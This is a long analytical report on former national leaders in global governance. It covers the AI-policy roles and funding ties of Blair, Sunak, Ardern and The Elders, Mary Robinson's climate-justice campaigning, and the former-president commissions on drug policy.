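Guterres was due to step down at the end of 2026 after ten years. In his farewell address to the General Assembly on the Tuesday, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. He has probably done more for AI governance than any other former head of government. He convened the Advisory Body whose ideas led to the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, and the Finnish announcement cites him by title. But he did all this with the staff, budget and right to be heard that came with his office.

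Hickok and colleagues write that the contest to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general opened in April with four candidates. Two were former presidents, Michelle Bachelet of Chile and Macky Sall of Senegal. When Bachelet was the UN's human rights chief, her office recommended banning some uses of AI.

AI became an issue in the race. On 16 September, AFP reported that one candidate wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, in a story Digital Journal published as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison was common by then, so the candidate could have made it without drawing on The Elders.

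Hickok and colleagues still treated the choice of the next Secretary-General as open on 11 November. They argued that it would be critical for AI governance, since the winner will decide how hard to push the initiatives Guterres started. The procedure makes it difficult for a candidate to campaign on AI governance, because the Security Council recommends one person to the General Assembly and each of the five permanent members can veto a name. Six days after AFP's story, the president of one permanent member told the Assembly that he rejected any global scheme to control AI.

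## Former leaders with ties to AI companies and donors

Some former leaders who speak to governments about AI want something different from Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, urges governments to adopt AI quickly. Rishi Sunak, who held the same office from 2022 to 2024, hosted the first AI summit and later became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister from 2017 to 2023, has presented a voluntary pact with technology companies as the model for AI governance. The organisers of the recent open letters did not name any of the three as signatories.

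All three have some tie to the technology industry, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss what they say. Campaigners also take money from people with opinions about AI. For former leaders and campaigners alike, it is fair to ask who funds them and whether the money came before the opinion.

### Tony Blair and rapid adoption

Blair runs the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which is part think tank and part consultancy to governments. It has more than 900 staff working in at least 45 countries, according to the New Statesman. In its reports, the institute urges governments to use AI throughout public services, introduce digital identity and link data that departments hold separately, including health records.

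The best case for hurrying is that delay harms people too. If a health service takes five years to approve software that reads scans well, some patients will be diagnosed late, and nobody will count them as victims of AI policy. Officials who use AI every day may also write better rules for it.

Blair has also addressed AI safety. In June 2023 he and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel that would test AI and could later support an international regulator. The Elders had called for a safety agency only weeks earlier, and the two proposals are more similar than Blair's reputation suggests.

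The institute's evidence for the benefits is weaker. In 2024 it estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time, but it relied on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge which tasks AI could do. Asking a chatbot is a poor way to determine this, although AI has improved so much since then that the estimate may turn out to be low.

Most of the criticism concerns money. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, has donated or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021 through his personal foundation, according to Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*. Lighthouse Reports (2025) found that Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, earned £1.1 billion from Britain's public sector between the start of 2022 and September 2025. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that countries should bring all their data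 together so that AI can use it, which is work Oracle would be an obvious bidder for.

The two newsrooms investigated the institute together, and the New Statesman published their findings, so these reports are one body of evidence. The financial findings are solid because they come from the institute's accounts and American non-profit filings. Top pay rose from $400,000 for the best-paid director in 2018 to $1.26 million for the top earner in 2023. The claims about influence are weaker because they rest on interviews with 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymous. Some described a culture of AI optimism that silenced nuanced views and came close to lobbying for Oracle, according to Agência Pública.

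The institute replies that Ellison is one of many major funders. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, has said there is "no conflict of interest" and that donations are ring-fenced. Blair takes no salary. Ring-fencing limits what each donation can pay for, but everyone at the institute presumably knows it would be much smaller without Ellison's money.

Blair's enthusiasm for this kind of technology predates the donations, since his government tried to introduce national identity cards. Ellison's money probably did less to change Blair's mind than to build a much larger organisation to spread views he already held. That size matters because a minister who wants an AI strategy can have the institute's staff draft one, whereas The Elders had about two dozen people to cover all their subjects. In September 2026, The Elders warned that leaders cannot govern an industry while depending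 on it for advice. They did not name the institute, but the warning applies fairly well to its business model.

### Rishi Sunak, Microsoft and Anthropic

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because it is hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understands. He also said that AI companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models, and he set up the AI Safety Institute so the government could test models itself.

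This position is reasonable because a law written in 2023 would mostly have been about chatbots and might have missed the agents that caused trouble in 2026. Its weakness is that the institute depended on companies' cooperation and had no legal power to stop a release, so it could discover a danger and be unable to do anything about it.

Former British ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking a job. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists seven appointments that the committee cleared for Sunak between December 2024 and October 2025. The last two were part-time advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft.

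ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) mentions little contact between Sunak and Anthropic, only a May 2023 roundtable that Dario Amodei attended and possible encounters at large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision Sunak had made specifically about the company, and ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see his job there as a reward.

Microsoft had more at stake. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job there notes that he announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment while in office, and that the company had an agreement with the government worth about £1.4 billion a year. But his government passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business, so his record on the company is mixed.

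The committee set the same five conditions for both jobs:

1. Sunak must not disclose or use privileged information from his time as a minister.
2. He must not lobby the UK government for the company, or use his contacts to give it an unfair advantage.
3. He must not advise the company on bids or contracts that relate to the UK government's work.
4. He must limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid anything that conflicts with his time as prime minister.
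5. He must not initiate any contact with the UK government on the company's behalf.

The ban on using privileged information has no end date. The other four conditions lasted two years from the day he left office in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, less than a year after he started either job. Parliament's own ban on paid lobbying still applies to him as an MP. The committee closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Barton, Philip*, three days after it published the two letters.

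The conditions on lobbying and contact cover only the UK government. They would not have stopped Sunak from talking to American or Indian officials on Anthropic's behalf, and he could advise both companies on geopolitics, which includes a good deal of international AI policy. This gap in the rules is understandable, since the committee's job was to protect the British government, and it is not evidence that he lobbied anyone.

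Sunak's pay is unusually well documented because MPs must register their earnings. The register lists Anthropic's payment of 3,547 shares (UK Parliament, 2026) and, in a later entry, the Microsoft fee (UK Parliament, 2026). TheyWorkForYou's *Rishi Sunak* (2026), a copy of the register on a site run by open-government campaigners, shows his other income.

| Payer | Period | Registered value | Estimated hours |
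| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Year to September 2026 | £373,000 | 70 |
| Microsoft | Year to October 2026 | £741,735 | 96 |
| Goldman Sachs | July to December 2025 | £1,096,544 | 175 |
| Makena Capital, for speaking | May 2025 | £156,435 | 2.5 |

Goldman Sachs paid him about as much for six months as the two AI companies together did for a year, and he earned far more per hour from a speech than from any of the three companies. Microsoft and Anthropic may therefore have been paying only the going rate for a former prime minister.

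Sunak gives the pay from both AI jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. That removes most of his personal financial motive, but perhaps not all his interest in how Anthropic does. The registered figure uses the company's valuation when the contract began. According to Shaires, which has an indirect stake in Anthropic, the company has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares are therefore probably now worth several times the registered figure.

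The letters about Sunak's roles at Microsoft and Anthropic state a reasonable concern that a former prime minister could seem to offer unfair access and influence at a time of intense lobbying over AI regulation. Hersey (2025), in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, wrote that the appointments had "alarmed" the committee, which is stronger than the wording of the letters.

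Sunak told the committee that he would work only with the companies' senior leadership and would have no contact with the UK government. He said that Anthropic had approached him, and that 14 years in finance and an understanding of world affairs made him a natural fit. His finance experience is relevant but common, and his understanding of world affairs surely comes partly from having been prime minister.

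### Jacinda Ardern and the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack live for 17 minutes. Facebook blocked or removed 1.5 million copies within a day, Ardern recalled in *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, her June 2023 article in *The Washington Post*. Two months after the attack, she and Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies voluntarily promise to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off the internet. More than 130 governments and organisations have since joined, according to Mediaweek.

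Ardern began her case for using the same approach on AI by admitting, much as Robinson did, that she was no AI expert and had strong views only on how to develop oversight, not on the details. In passages that appear in NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*, she complained that many people were calling for guardrails but nobody could say how to build them. That criticism fairly applies to several of the open letters that other former leaders signed. She saw collaboration as the only option because the technology was changing so quickly.

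Her model is fast, taking two months compared with almost 13 years for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Reluctant countries can also join later. The United States stayed out in 2019, citing free speech, and joined in 2021 under a new president. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). Members warned at the time that, without safeguards, terrorists would inevitably weaponize advanced AI.

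It is less clear how well the Call works. Ardern overstated its success when she told Mediaweek that platforms now have a "civil defence-style model" for livestreamed violence, and that this is why the same kind of thing no longer happens. In May 2022 a gunman livestreamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch. The platform cut him off within two minutes, a real improvement on 2019, but someone had already saved the video, and a copy on another site got millions of views.

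AI is also a harder case. Social media companies lose almost nothing by deleting a massacre video, and hosting one embarrasses them. A company that holds back a frontier model could lose its lead over its rivals, so a voluntary promise is most likely to fail when it matters most. Platforms can also delete a video after it appears, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The Call is probably a better guide to dealing with AI-generated propaganda than to controlling the development of dangerous systems.

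Ardern's ties to companies come from running the Christchurch Call. She served without pay as New Zealand's envoy for the Call after leaving office and is now patron of the Christchurch Call Foundation, according to the Council on Foundations' *Right Honourable Dame Jacinda Ardern*. She has also promoted the Call at an event co-organised by Microsoft, described in GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*. She needs companies to stay in the voluntary pact, so she has a reason to be polite about them. But she chose this voluntary approach in 2019, before AI companies had any interest in it, and she attributes her views to "bitter experience".

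### Who pays for The Elders' work on AI

When The Elders published their London declaration in March 2026, they thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for supporting their work on AI but did not state an amount. The foundation is named after the founder of IDG, a technology publisher, and says it has given $500 million in grants over the past decade. In 2025 it gave more than $75 million to AI projects in 149 grants, including one to the UN's office for digital technology, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025).

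The foundation promotes AI by paying for newsrooms, farm advisers and aid organisations to use it. Its president, Vilas Dhar, argues that AI can strengthen democracy and protect human rights when people decide how to apply it. Dhar sat on the UN advisory body that in 2024 chose not to recommend an international AI agency.

The Elders no longer ask for an agency either, but the foundation's money probably doesn't explain why. They had dropped the request by October 2024, and even in 2025 they had no earmarked grant for AI. The money might make them slower to ask for an agency again, but that is a guess.

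The Future of Life Institute's $294,160 for the 2024 campaign is easier to assess, because the institute published the amount and its demands are well known. It wants tighter limits on AI than The Elders do. The money does not seem to have bought their agreement, since by September 2026 they were writing that the goal of cooperation was not to slow progress, although Robinson did sign the institute's statement on superintelligence. The institute's own donors include Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, eight years before he started an AI company, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who provided most of its endowment.

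Like Blair, Sunak and Ardern, the campaigners have some contact with the industry. The Elders say on their AI page that they plan to engage with frontier AI companies. Kate Crawford, who signed the London declaration, is a senior researcher at Microsoft, which also hired Sunak.

The sums are very different, though. Ellison's gifts and pledges to Blair's institute would cover The Elders' entire 2025 income for about 70 years.

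### How many former leaders go into business

Sunak's career since leaving office is not very unusual. In *Blair Disease?*, Baturo and Mikhaylov (2016) found that one in seven heads of state and government of democracies from 1960 to 2010 went into the private sector afterwards. Leaders were more likely to do so if they had governed an English-speaking country, and their personal background and the level of chief executive pay also mattered. As a former banker who governed Britain, Sunak is close to typical of the leaders who made this move.

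Economic growth and cuts in state spending were also often associated with a later business career. Baturo and Mikhaylov found no evidence that leaders chose policies with a future job in mind, although the association could look like companies rewarding politicians who had helped them. Leaders who believe in markets may simply be more likely both to cut spending and to enjoy working in business.

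Fortunato Musella, an Italian political scientist, is more worried. *Presidents in business* (Musella, 2014) describes a recent change from retiring quietly to making money from prestige and contacts. In *Ministerial and Presidential business careers raises questions* (Musella, 2015), he argued that the prospect of a business career could limit what leaders feel free to do in office. He found that 21.4% of the roles former presidents take are in business and consultancy. This does not contradict the figure of one in seven, because one person can hold several roles.

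Well-paid careers after office may do some good. Baturo argues in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* that rulers give up power more readily when they have something to go to. Business links can also serve a cause. Cooper, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, points out that Nelson Mandela spent considerable time getting companies to support the fight against HIV/AIDS, although he adds that nobody matched the scale of Blair's and Bill Clinton's corporate activities.

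Baturo and Mikhaylov's data stop in 2010, long before AI companies were rich enough to hire former prime ministers. Their test also concerns decisions leaders made in office. Their finding does not show whether a job or a donation changes what former leaders later tell governments, which is the more pressing question for AI governance.

### What disclosure can settle

Public records reliably show amounts and dates, and the dates can rule out the crudest accusations. For example, Sunak argued against rushing to regulate AI two years before Anthropic or Microsoft hired him.

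How much the public can learn about these ties depends mostly on which disclosure rules apply. Sunak's exact fees are public because he is still an MP, but he could stop registering new ones if he left Parliament. Blair left in 2007, so reporters had to piece together his institute's funding from accounts and foreign tax filings. The Elders publish accounts as a charity, but the press release that thanks the McGovern Foundation doesn't include the amount it gave.

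Even complete records would not show what Sunak tells Anthropic's executives, what Blair's staff leave out of a report because it might annoy a donor, or what either man would have said without the money. People also tend to work for organisations they already agree with, and their entries in a register would look the same if they had been bought.

It would be better evidence if someone took a position that could cost their funder money. Crawford, whose employer Microsoft sells technology to armed forces, did something like this when she signed a declaration criticising them for rushing commercial AI into weapons. A minister taking advice from Blair's institute could ask when it last recommended something that would lose Oracle a contract.

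## Robinson and climate justice

Mary Robinson campaigned on climate change for well over a decade before she first spoke about AI. Her climate work is the closest precedent for her AI advocacy, and it has gone on long enough for outsiders to check some of its results.

Grassroots campaigners were already using the phrase "climate justice" by 2000, before Robinson adopted it. She uses it to argue that the people whom climate change harms most have usually done the least to cause it, so the countries that grew rich on fossil fuels owe them help. She also uses it to point out that governments can hurt people while cutting emissions. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is climate justice?* (2015), she gave the examples of hydroelectric reservoirs that force communities to move and biofuels that push up food prices.

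Robinson set up the Mary Robinson Foundation – Climate Justice in 2010. Its seven principles ranged from better education to a demand that the countries most responsible for emissions, and most able to act, cut theirs first. In its closing report, the Mary Robinson Foundation (2019) wrote that the principles came from existing human rights law and did not require anything new. This made them easier for governments to accept, but it also limited how much governments would have to change after accepting them.

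### What the foundation and the UN gave her

The foundation considered Robinson's ability to bring people together one of its main assets. Ministers are more likely to attend an event if a former president hosts it. At a conference in Dublin in April 2013, for example, a woman who trained people to use solar dryers in Vanuatu and a grassroots representative from Malawi met Ireland's president and foreign minister. The foundation also ran a network of more than 55 prominent women, including ministers, who worked on gender and climate change.

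In July 2014 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon also made Robinson his special envoy for climate change. She was to talk to heads of state and government before a summit that September and advise him on what she heard (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints Mary Robinson of Ireland Special Envoy for Climate Change*, 2014). IISD (2014), a research institute that reports on environmental talks, expected her to stay in the post until the Paris climate conference at the end of 2015. In 2016 Ban appointed her and Kenya's UN ambassador as joint envoys to raise the alarm about droughts and floods linked to El Niño.

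Governments can more easily refuse a meeting with a campaigner than with the Secretary-General's envoy, who will report back to him. Ban had already appointed two other former leaders, John Kufuor of Ghana and Jens Stoltenberg of Norway, to the same job (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints John Kufuor of Ghana, Jens Stoltenberg of Norway Special Envoys*). But Robinson also had a foundation with its own staff and agenda, so she could follow up on conversations she had as envoy.

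### How human rights got into the Paris Agreement

Before Robinson's foundation got going, governments had agreed at the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún to respect human rights in all their climate action. The foundation later found that few countries were acting on the agreement. One practical problem was that human rights diplomats and climate negotiators worked in separate meetings, and small countries had few people to spare for either.

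The treaty that governments planned to adopt in Paris in December 2015 was a chance to repeat the commitment in a stronger form. The idea reached the text in six steps:

1. On 16 January 2015 Robinson discussed human rights and climate change with Cecilia Rebong, the Philippine ambassador to the UN in Geneva, according to the Philippine Permanent Mission in Geneva's *UN Special Envoy for Climate Change discusses human rights and climate change* (2015).
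2. On 7 February, the day before climate negotiators met in Geneva, the foundation and the UN human rights office held a discussion on climate justice. The idea for a pledge arose there, according to the Mary Robinson Foundation's *Geneva Pledge on Human Rights and Climate Action announced* (2015).
3. On 13 February Costa Rica announced the pledge on behalf of 18 countries. In *The Geneva Pledge for Human Rights in Climate Action* (2015), they promised to share knowledge between their human rights and climate officials and to try to include human rights expertise in their climate delegations. The draft treaty from that meeting had three references to human rights in its opening part, all in the square brackets that negotiators put around disputed words, according to *Tracing the twists and turns of COP21 treaty-in-the-making*.
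4. In April González-Sanz, Limon and colleagues (2015), in *Human rights focus can strengthen Paris climate deal*, made the case in public. Manuel González-Sanz was Costa Rica's foreign minister, and his co-authors included Robinson and Rebong. In August the foundation and Costa Rica brought the pledge's signatories together again in Bonn.
5. On 5 December, in Paris, human rights were still in the draft of Article 2, which sets out the treaty's purpose. Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed having them there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human rights climate pact under fire* (2015).
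6. Negotiators then took human rights out of Article 2 and kept them in the preamble, the introduction to the treaty. Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December.

In the preamble to the Paris Agreement, governments agreed that when they act on climate change they should "respect, promote and consider their respective obligations on human rights" (UNFCCC, *Eleventh preambular paragraph of the Paris Agreement*). In a second passage, they noted "the importance for some of the concept of 'climate justice'".

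Neither passage has much legal force. A preamble does not create duties of its own, although judges can use it to interpret the articles that follow. The wording is also weak. "Should" makes a recommendation, whereas "shall" would have imposed a requirement. "Respective obligations" are the ones each country already had, and "for some" lets any government say that climate justice is not important to it.

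At the time, one critic called the move to the preamble tokenistic, according to The Hindu's *Draft Paris agreement disappoints civil society*. Devex's *Activists sound alarm as human rights guidelines are dropped at COP* reported that human rights disappeared from the draft guidelines for national climate plans in 2018, when governments were writing the rules for carrying out the agreement.

Courts have since made more use of the link between human rights and climate change than the negotiators did. The legal scholars Savaresi and Heri describe how judges and human rights bodies have used the Paris Agreement, including its temperature goals, to assess what states owe people. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change, though Switzerland's duty came from the European Convention on Human Rights, not from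 the Paris preamble.

### How much of this was Robinson's doing?

There is good evidence that Robinson helped bring about the Geneva Pledge. Her foundation co-hosted the meeting where the idea came up, and the dates fit. Robinson credited Costa Rica with the idea in her World Economic Forum interview. That is consistent with the foundation's account if a Costa Rican diplomat proposed it at that meeting.

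Robinson's link to the preamble is weaker. The 18 governments did not ask in their pledge for the new treaty to mention human rights, though many presumably wanted it to. Trade unions, indigenous peoples' groups, women's groups and others were lobbying for it, and negotiators could have copied a line from the Cancún Agreements without help. France, which ran the Paris conference, signed the pledge and made climate justice a theme of its presidency. Robinson probably helped organise the governments that defended the human rights language, but some reference to human rights might well have survived without her.

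The foundation was more confident, claiming a part in "ten binding decisions or resolutions" at the UN. But its examples include resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council and the European Parliament, which do not bind governments. It also wrote that, as a "direct result" of its work, climate justice had gone from a near-taboo to an accepted approach.

Its own figures on who was using the language of climate justice are more mixed:

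| Who used it | 2011 study | 2015 study | 2018 study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World leaders | 6 | 34 | 4 |
| Statements at UN climate conferences | 6 | 18 | 7 |
| National officials and politicians | 11 | 27 | 100 |
| Companies | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The foundation reasonably attributes the 2015 peak among world leaders to the number of them who spoke in Paris. The lasting increase is among national officials. The foundation also found that 57 of the 94 countries that reported to the UN on climate change in 2017 and 2018 connected it with human rights. That was 68% above its 2011 baseline. These numbers are better evidence than a list of resolutions, but they cannot separate the foundation's influence from that of the Paris Agreement.

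### The argument with Sultan Al Jaber

On 21 November 2023 Robinson spoke at an online event with Sultan Al Jaber. Al Jaber ran Adnoc, the state oil company of the United Arab Emirates, and was about to preside over COP28, that year's UN climate conference in Dubai.

Robinson told Al Jaber that the conference could decide to phase out fossil fuels, and that as the head of an oil company he could take that decision "with more credibility". He answered that he had come for a "sober and mature conversation" and would not join an alarmist one. He said there was "no science out there, or no scenario out there" in which a phase-out is what would keep warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris Agreement. She asked about Adnoc's plans to invest in more fossil fuels, and he told her she was reading biased media. He then asked her for a roadmap that would not "take the world back into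 caves". He also said a phase-out was inevitable and essential, which was left out of the headlines.

The event was live, but the remarks became news only when the Guardian and the Centre for Climate Reporting published them on 3 December, after the conference had begun. The Centre for Climate Reporting's *COP28 president says there is ‘no science’ behind demands for phase-out* (2023) quotes the exchange at length.

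Al Jaber was right in a narrow sense, since scenarios that meet the 1.5°C limit usually leave some fossil fuels in use in 2050. But a UN report that November had recommended almost ending coal production by 2040 and cutting oil and gas production by three quarters by 2050. These cuts are much closer to what Robinson was asking for than to Adnoc's expansion plans.

In Axios' *COP28 president says there's "no science" in fossil fuel phase-out calls* (2023), an analyst at the climate consultancy E3G said the video increased the pressure on Al Jaber, while his spokesperson said it contained nothing new. Al Jaber told reporters that he respected the science.

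Robinson did not mention the row when she reached Dubai. According to The Irish Times' *World at critical juncture as urgent phase out of fossil fuels needed* (2023), she called for a decision to phase out all fossil fuels. She also wanted governments to avoid the word "unabated", which would exempt fuels burned with carbon-capture equipment.

Governments met neither of her demands. Their agreement of 13 December called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" and kept the word "unabated" in a line about coal. It was still the first agreement at a UN climate conference to call for moving away from all fossil fuels, and Al Jaber may have pushed harder for it to prove his critics wrong. But more than 100 countries had supported a phase-out before the video was reported. António Guterres had also demanded a phase-out two days before the report, and leaked documents about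 oil deals had already embarrassed the hosts. There is no sign that the exchange changed any government's position.

Robinson's question did get Al Jaber, the president of the conference, to reveal on camera what he thought. A journalist might have managed that too, but Al Jaber would probably have been more careful when answering one.

### The failure in Antalya

Governments have since struggled to repeat even the Dubai wording. At COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, Robinson asked for a strong commitment to end fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *Mary Robinson says Cop30 summit must signpost stronger action on fossil fuels*, 2025). RTÉ reported that the final deal did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil drew up a voluntary roadmap for moving away from them and presented it a year later at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. Its conference president told delegates that the roadmap was "not a mandate" (Dunne,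 *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*, 2026).

The Antalya conference was the longest in the history of the talks. Turkey and Australia, which ran it together, proposed a final "Antalya pact" without a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the last hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments did adopt many smaller decisions. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

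Robinson responded for The Elders the same day, 22 November, in *Mary Robinson on COP31’s inability to deliver an agreement* (2026). She accused Turkey and Australia of a "shameful lack of leadership", Saudi Arabia and Russia of obstructing any mention of fossil fuels, and wealthy countries of delaying clarity on adaptation funding. She defended the decision to reject the pact, writing that "we cannot accept a watered-down deal in a world on fire".

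*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), however, blamed the EU for threatening to walk out, and reported that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Chatterjee and Kung wrote it for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources, and some developing countries, including Fiji and Panama, were closer to the EU's position.

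The dispute is difficult for Robinson's idea because both sides could appeal to climate justice. Island states need fossil fuel use to fall quickly. Poorer countries with oil, gas or growing energy needs can argue that richer ones should pay first. Her principles support both demands but offer no way to decide which one to give up in a negotiation.

Robinson also went to Antalya to defend the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. In October, governments had failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the panel should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The Elders published a statement supporting the panel on 9 November, and a week later Robinson warned countries at the conference not to undermine it, according to The Irish Times' *Mary Robinson warns countries at Cop31 against undermining IPCC scientists* (2026).

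### What carries over to AI

When Robinson took up climate change, governments had already built most of the institutions that AI governance lacks. They had set up the IPCC in 1988, adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and held conferences under it since 1995. In 2015 governments already had a draft treaty and a deadline, so she did not have to persuade anyone to negotiate, and her allies could work on a few disputed words.

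No such draft exists for a general global treaty on AI, and the UN's panel and dialogue on AI are still new. The Council of Europe's AI treaty includes human rights in its binding articles, which Robinson's allies did not achieve in Paris, but it is not global. Autonomous weapons are the closest match because governments already have a text to argue over.

Her method in 2015 would be easier to copy. The foundation brought together officials who rarely met, let a willing small country announce the result, and then kept working with the governments that had signed. This was cheap and did not need American or Chinese consent. The Elders could try something similar with the Geneva diplomats who work on human rights and those who follow the AI dialogue. So far their AI work has relied more on declarations, although the September 2026 forum on autonomous weapons was a step toward this method.

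The climate justice argument applies only partly to AI. Most countries have no leading AI company and little say over risks that a few firms create, much as Kiribati has little say over other countries' emissions. But if people lost control of an advanced AI system, Americans and Chinese would be in danger too. That could give their governments a selfish reason to act, which appeals to climate justice have rarely given large emitters.

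Robinson also knows much less about AI than about climate change. By 2023 she had worked on climate change for about 20 years and could challenge Al Jaber on his own company's investments. The head of an AI company could more easily dismiss her questions with a technical answer. She could still ask who has the power to stop a release, and he might find that harder to avoid.

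## Drug policy and nuclear weapons

On climate change, Mary Robinson mostly pushed governments further in a direction they had already accepted. Former leaders who campaigned on drugs and nuclear weapons had a harder task, because they wanted governments to abandon policies the governments still defended. Many had carried out the same policies themselves.

The drug reformers got a hearing at the UN, though the treaties they criticised are still in force. The nuclear campaigners asked 22 governments to join a treaty banning the weapons, and none has joined.

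### Two commissions on drugs

UN treaties, the first from 1961, require governments to restrict drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis to medical and scientific use. In 2008 three former presidents, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico (now one of The Elders), Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and César Gaviria of Colombia, set up a commission to examine how these restrictions were working in Latin America.

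The 17 members of the Latin American Commission on Drugs and Democracy (2009) concluded that destroying crops, intercepting shipments and prosecuting users had not produced the promised results. They wanted governments to treat addicts as patients and concentrate police work on organised crime. They proposed only that governments "evaluate" whether to decriminalise possession of cannabis for personal use.

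Brookings' *Drugs and Democracy* (2009), the transcript of the report's launch in Washington, illustrates their strategy. Cardoso said that their main audience was public opinion in Latin America, so they had recruited editors, newspaper owners and novelists. Gaviria argued from Colombia's experience that the $6 billion the United States had spent on Plan Colombia, its programme of military and police aid, had greatly improved security but had done nothing to reduce the flow of drugs. He cited a 27% increase in 2007 in the area planted with coca, the raw material for cocaine. The choice of year favoured his argument, since the area shrank in 2008, but by 2017 it was far larger than when he spoke.

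The commissioners published their report in February 2009, a month before ministers met in Vienna to finish a ten-year review of UN drug policy, according to UNGASS on Drugs' *Toward a Paradigm Shift* (2009). The ministers kept the existing approach and gave themselves until 2019 to eliminate illegal drugs or reduce them significantly.

The three former presidents tried again with a worldwide group, the 19-member Global Commission on Drug Policy. Its report, *War on Drugs* (2011), went well beyond the earlier one. The commission wanted governments to stop punishing people who use drugs without harming others, to experiment with legal, regulated markets, especially for cannabis, and to treat farmers, couriers and small dealers more leniently.

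The commissioners supported their case with UN estimates that between 1998 and 2008 the number of people using opiates grew by 34.5%, cocaine by 27% and cannabis by 8.5%. But the 2008 numbers are midpoints of a very wide range, and the UN's own best estimate was lower. The world's population also grew by about 13% in those years, so by these figures the share of people using cannabis fell slightly. The figures still show that governments had come nowhere near a drug-free world.

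The World's *Global war on drugs has failed, international commission says* called the commission's members "a group of high-profile former world leaders". Only four of the 19 were former heads of state or government: the three founders and Ruth Dreifuss of Switzerland. The others included Kofi Annan and Richard Branson, who had co-founded The Elders. There were also two Americans few could dismiss as radicals: George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, and Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank.

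### What needed a sitting president

Juan Manuel Santos was president of Colombia when the Global Commission's report came out. He had been Gaviria's trade minister in the early 1990s, so the reformers had an easy way to reach him. In November 2011 he told *The Observer*, a British newspaper, that he would welcome legalisation if the rest of the world thought it was the answer. But he did not want to lead the movement, because he thought he would be crucified for it.

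Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia became willing to lead on drug reform once other presidents also called for it. Otto Pérez Molina, a retired general, became president of Guatemala in January 2012 and proposed legalising drugs the following month. In April Santos hosted a summit of the region's leaders in Cartagena, where they asked the Organization of American States to study alternatives to existing drug policy. That autumn Santos, Pérez Molina and Felipe Calderón of Mexico jointly called on the UN to review its approach. In December the General Assembly agreed to hold a special session on drugs in early 2016, three years before the next review was due.

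Former presidents could not have made that request, because a government had to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, as Trinidad and Tobago did for an international criminal court in 1989. The two commissions had made the subject more respectable, and it was probably easier for Santos to raise it after Gaviria, Zedillo and Cardoso had faced the first criticism. But drug gangs were killing thousands of people a year in Mexico and Central America, which gave the three sitting presidents a strong reason to act even without the commissions. The commissions may have affected the timing of the request and the arguments for it more than the decision to make it.

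The special session took place in New York from 19 to 21 April 2016. Governments had negotiated the final document in Vienna beforehand and adopted it on the first day, before most of the speeches. They made some real changes:

- They gave human rights a chapter of their own, alongside health and law enforcement.
- They encouraged alternatives to punishment for minor offences.
- They supported wider access to painkillers and to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.
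- They acknowledged that the treaties leave countries some freedom to design their own policies.

The document also left the core of the system unchanged, reaffirming all three drug treaties and the aim of a society free of drug abuse. Governments could not agree to condemn the death penalty for drug offences, or even to use the phrase "harm reduction", although they endorsed some of the measures it covers, such as clean needles for people who inject drugs. Some governments and campaigners had wanted an expert group to review the system but did not get one. The Global Commission said it was deeply disappointed.

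Santos could do more at home. His government stopped spraying coca fields with weedkiller from aircraft in 2015 and legalised medical cannabis. In the peace agreement with the FARC, it also promised to help coca farmers switch to other crops. The results were mixed. By the UN's count, the area under coca more than tripled between 2013 and 2017, partly because some farmers planted more in the hope of being paid to stop. Critics of his approach can fairly cite that figure, as he and Gaviria cited earlier figures against prohibition.

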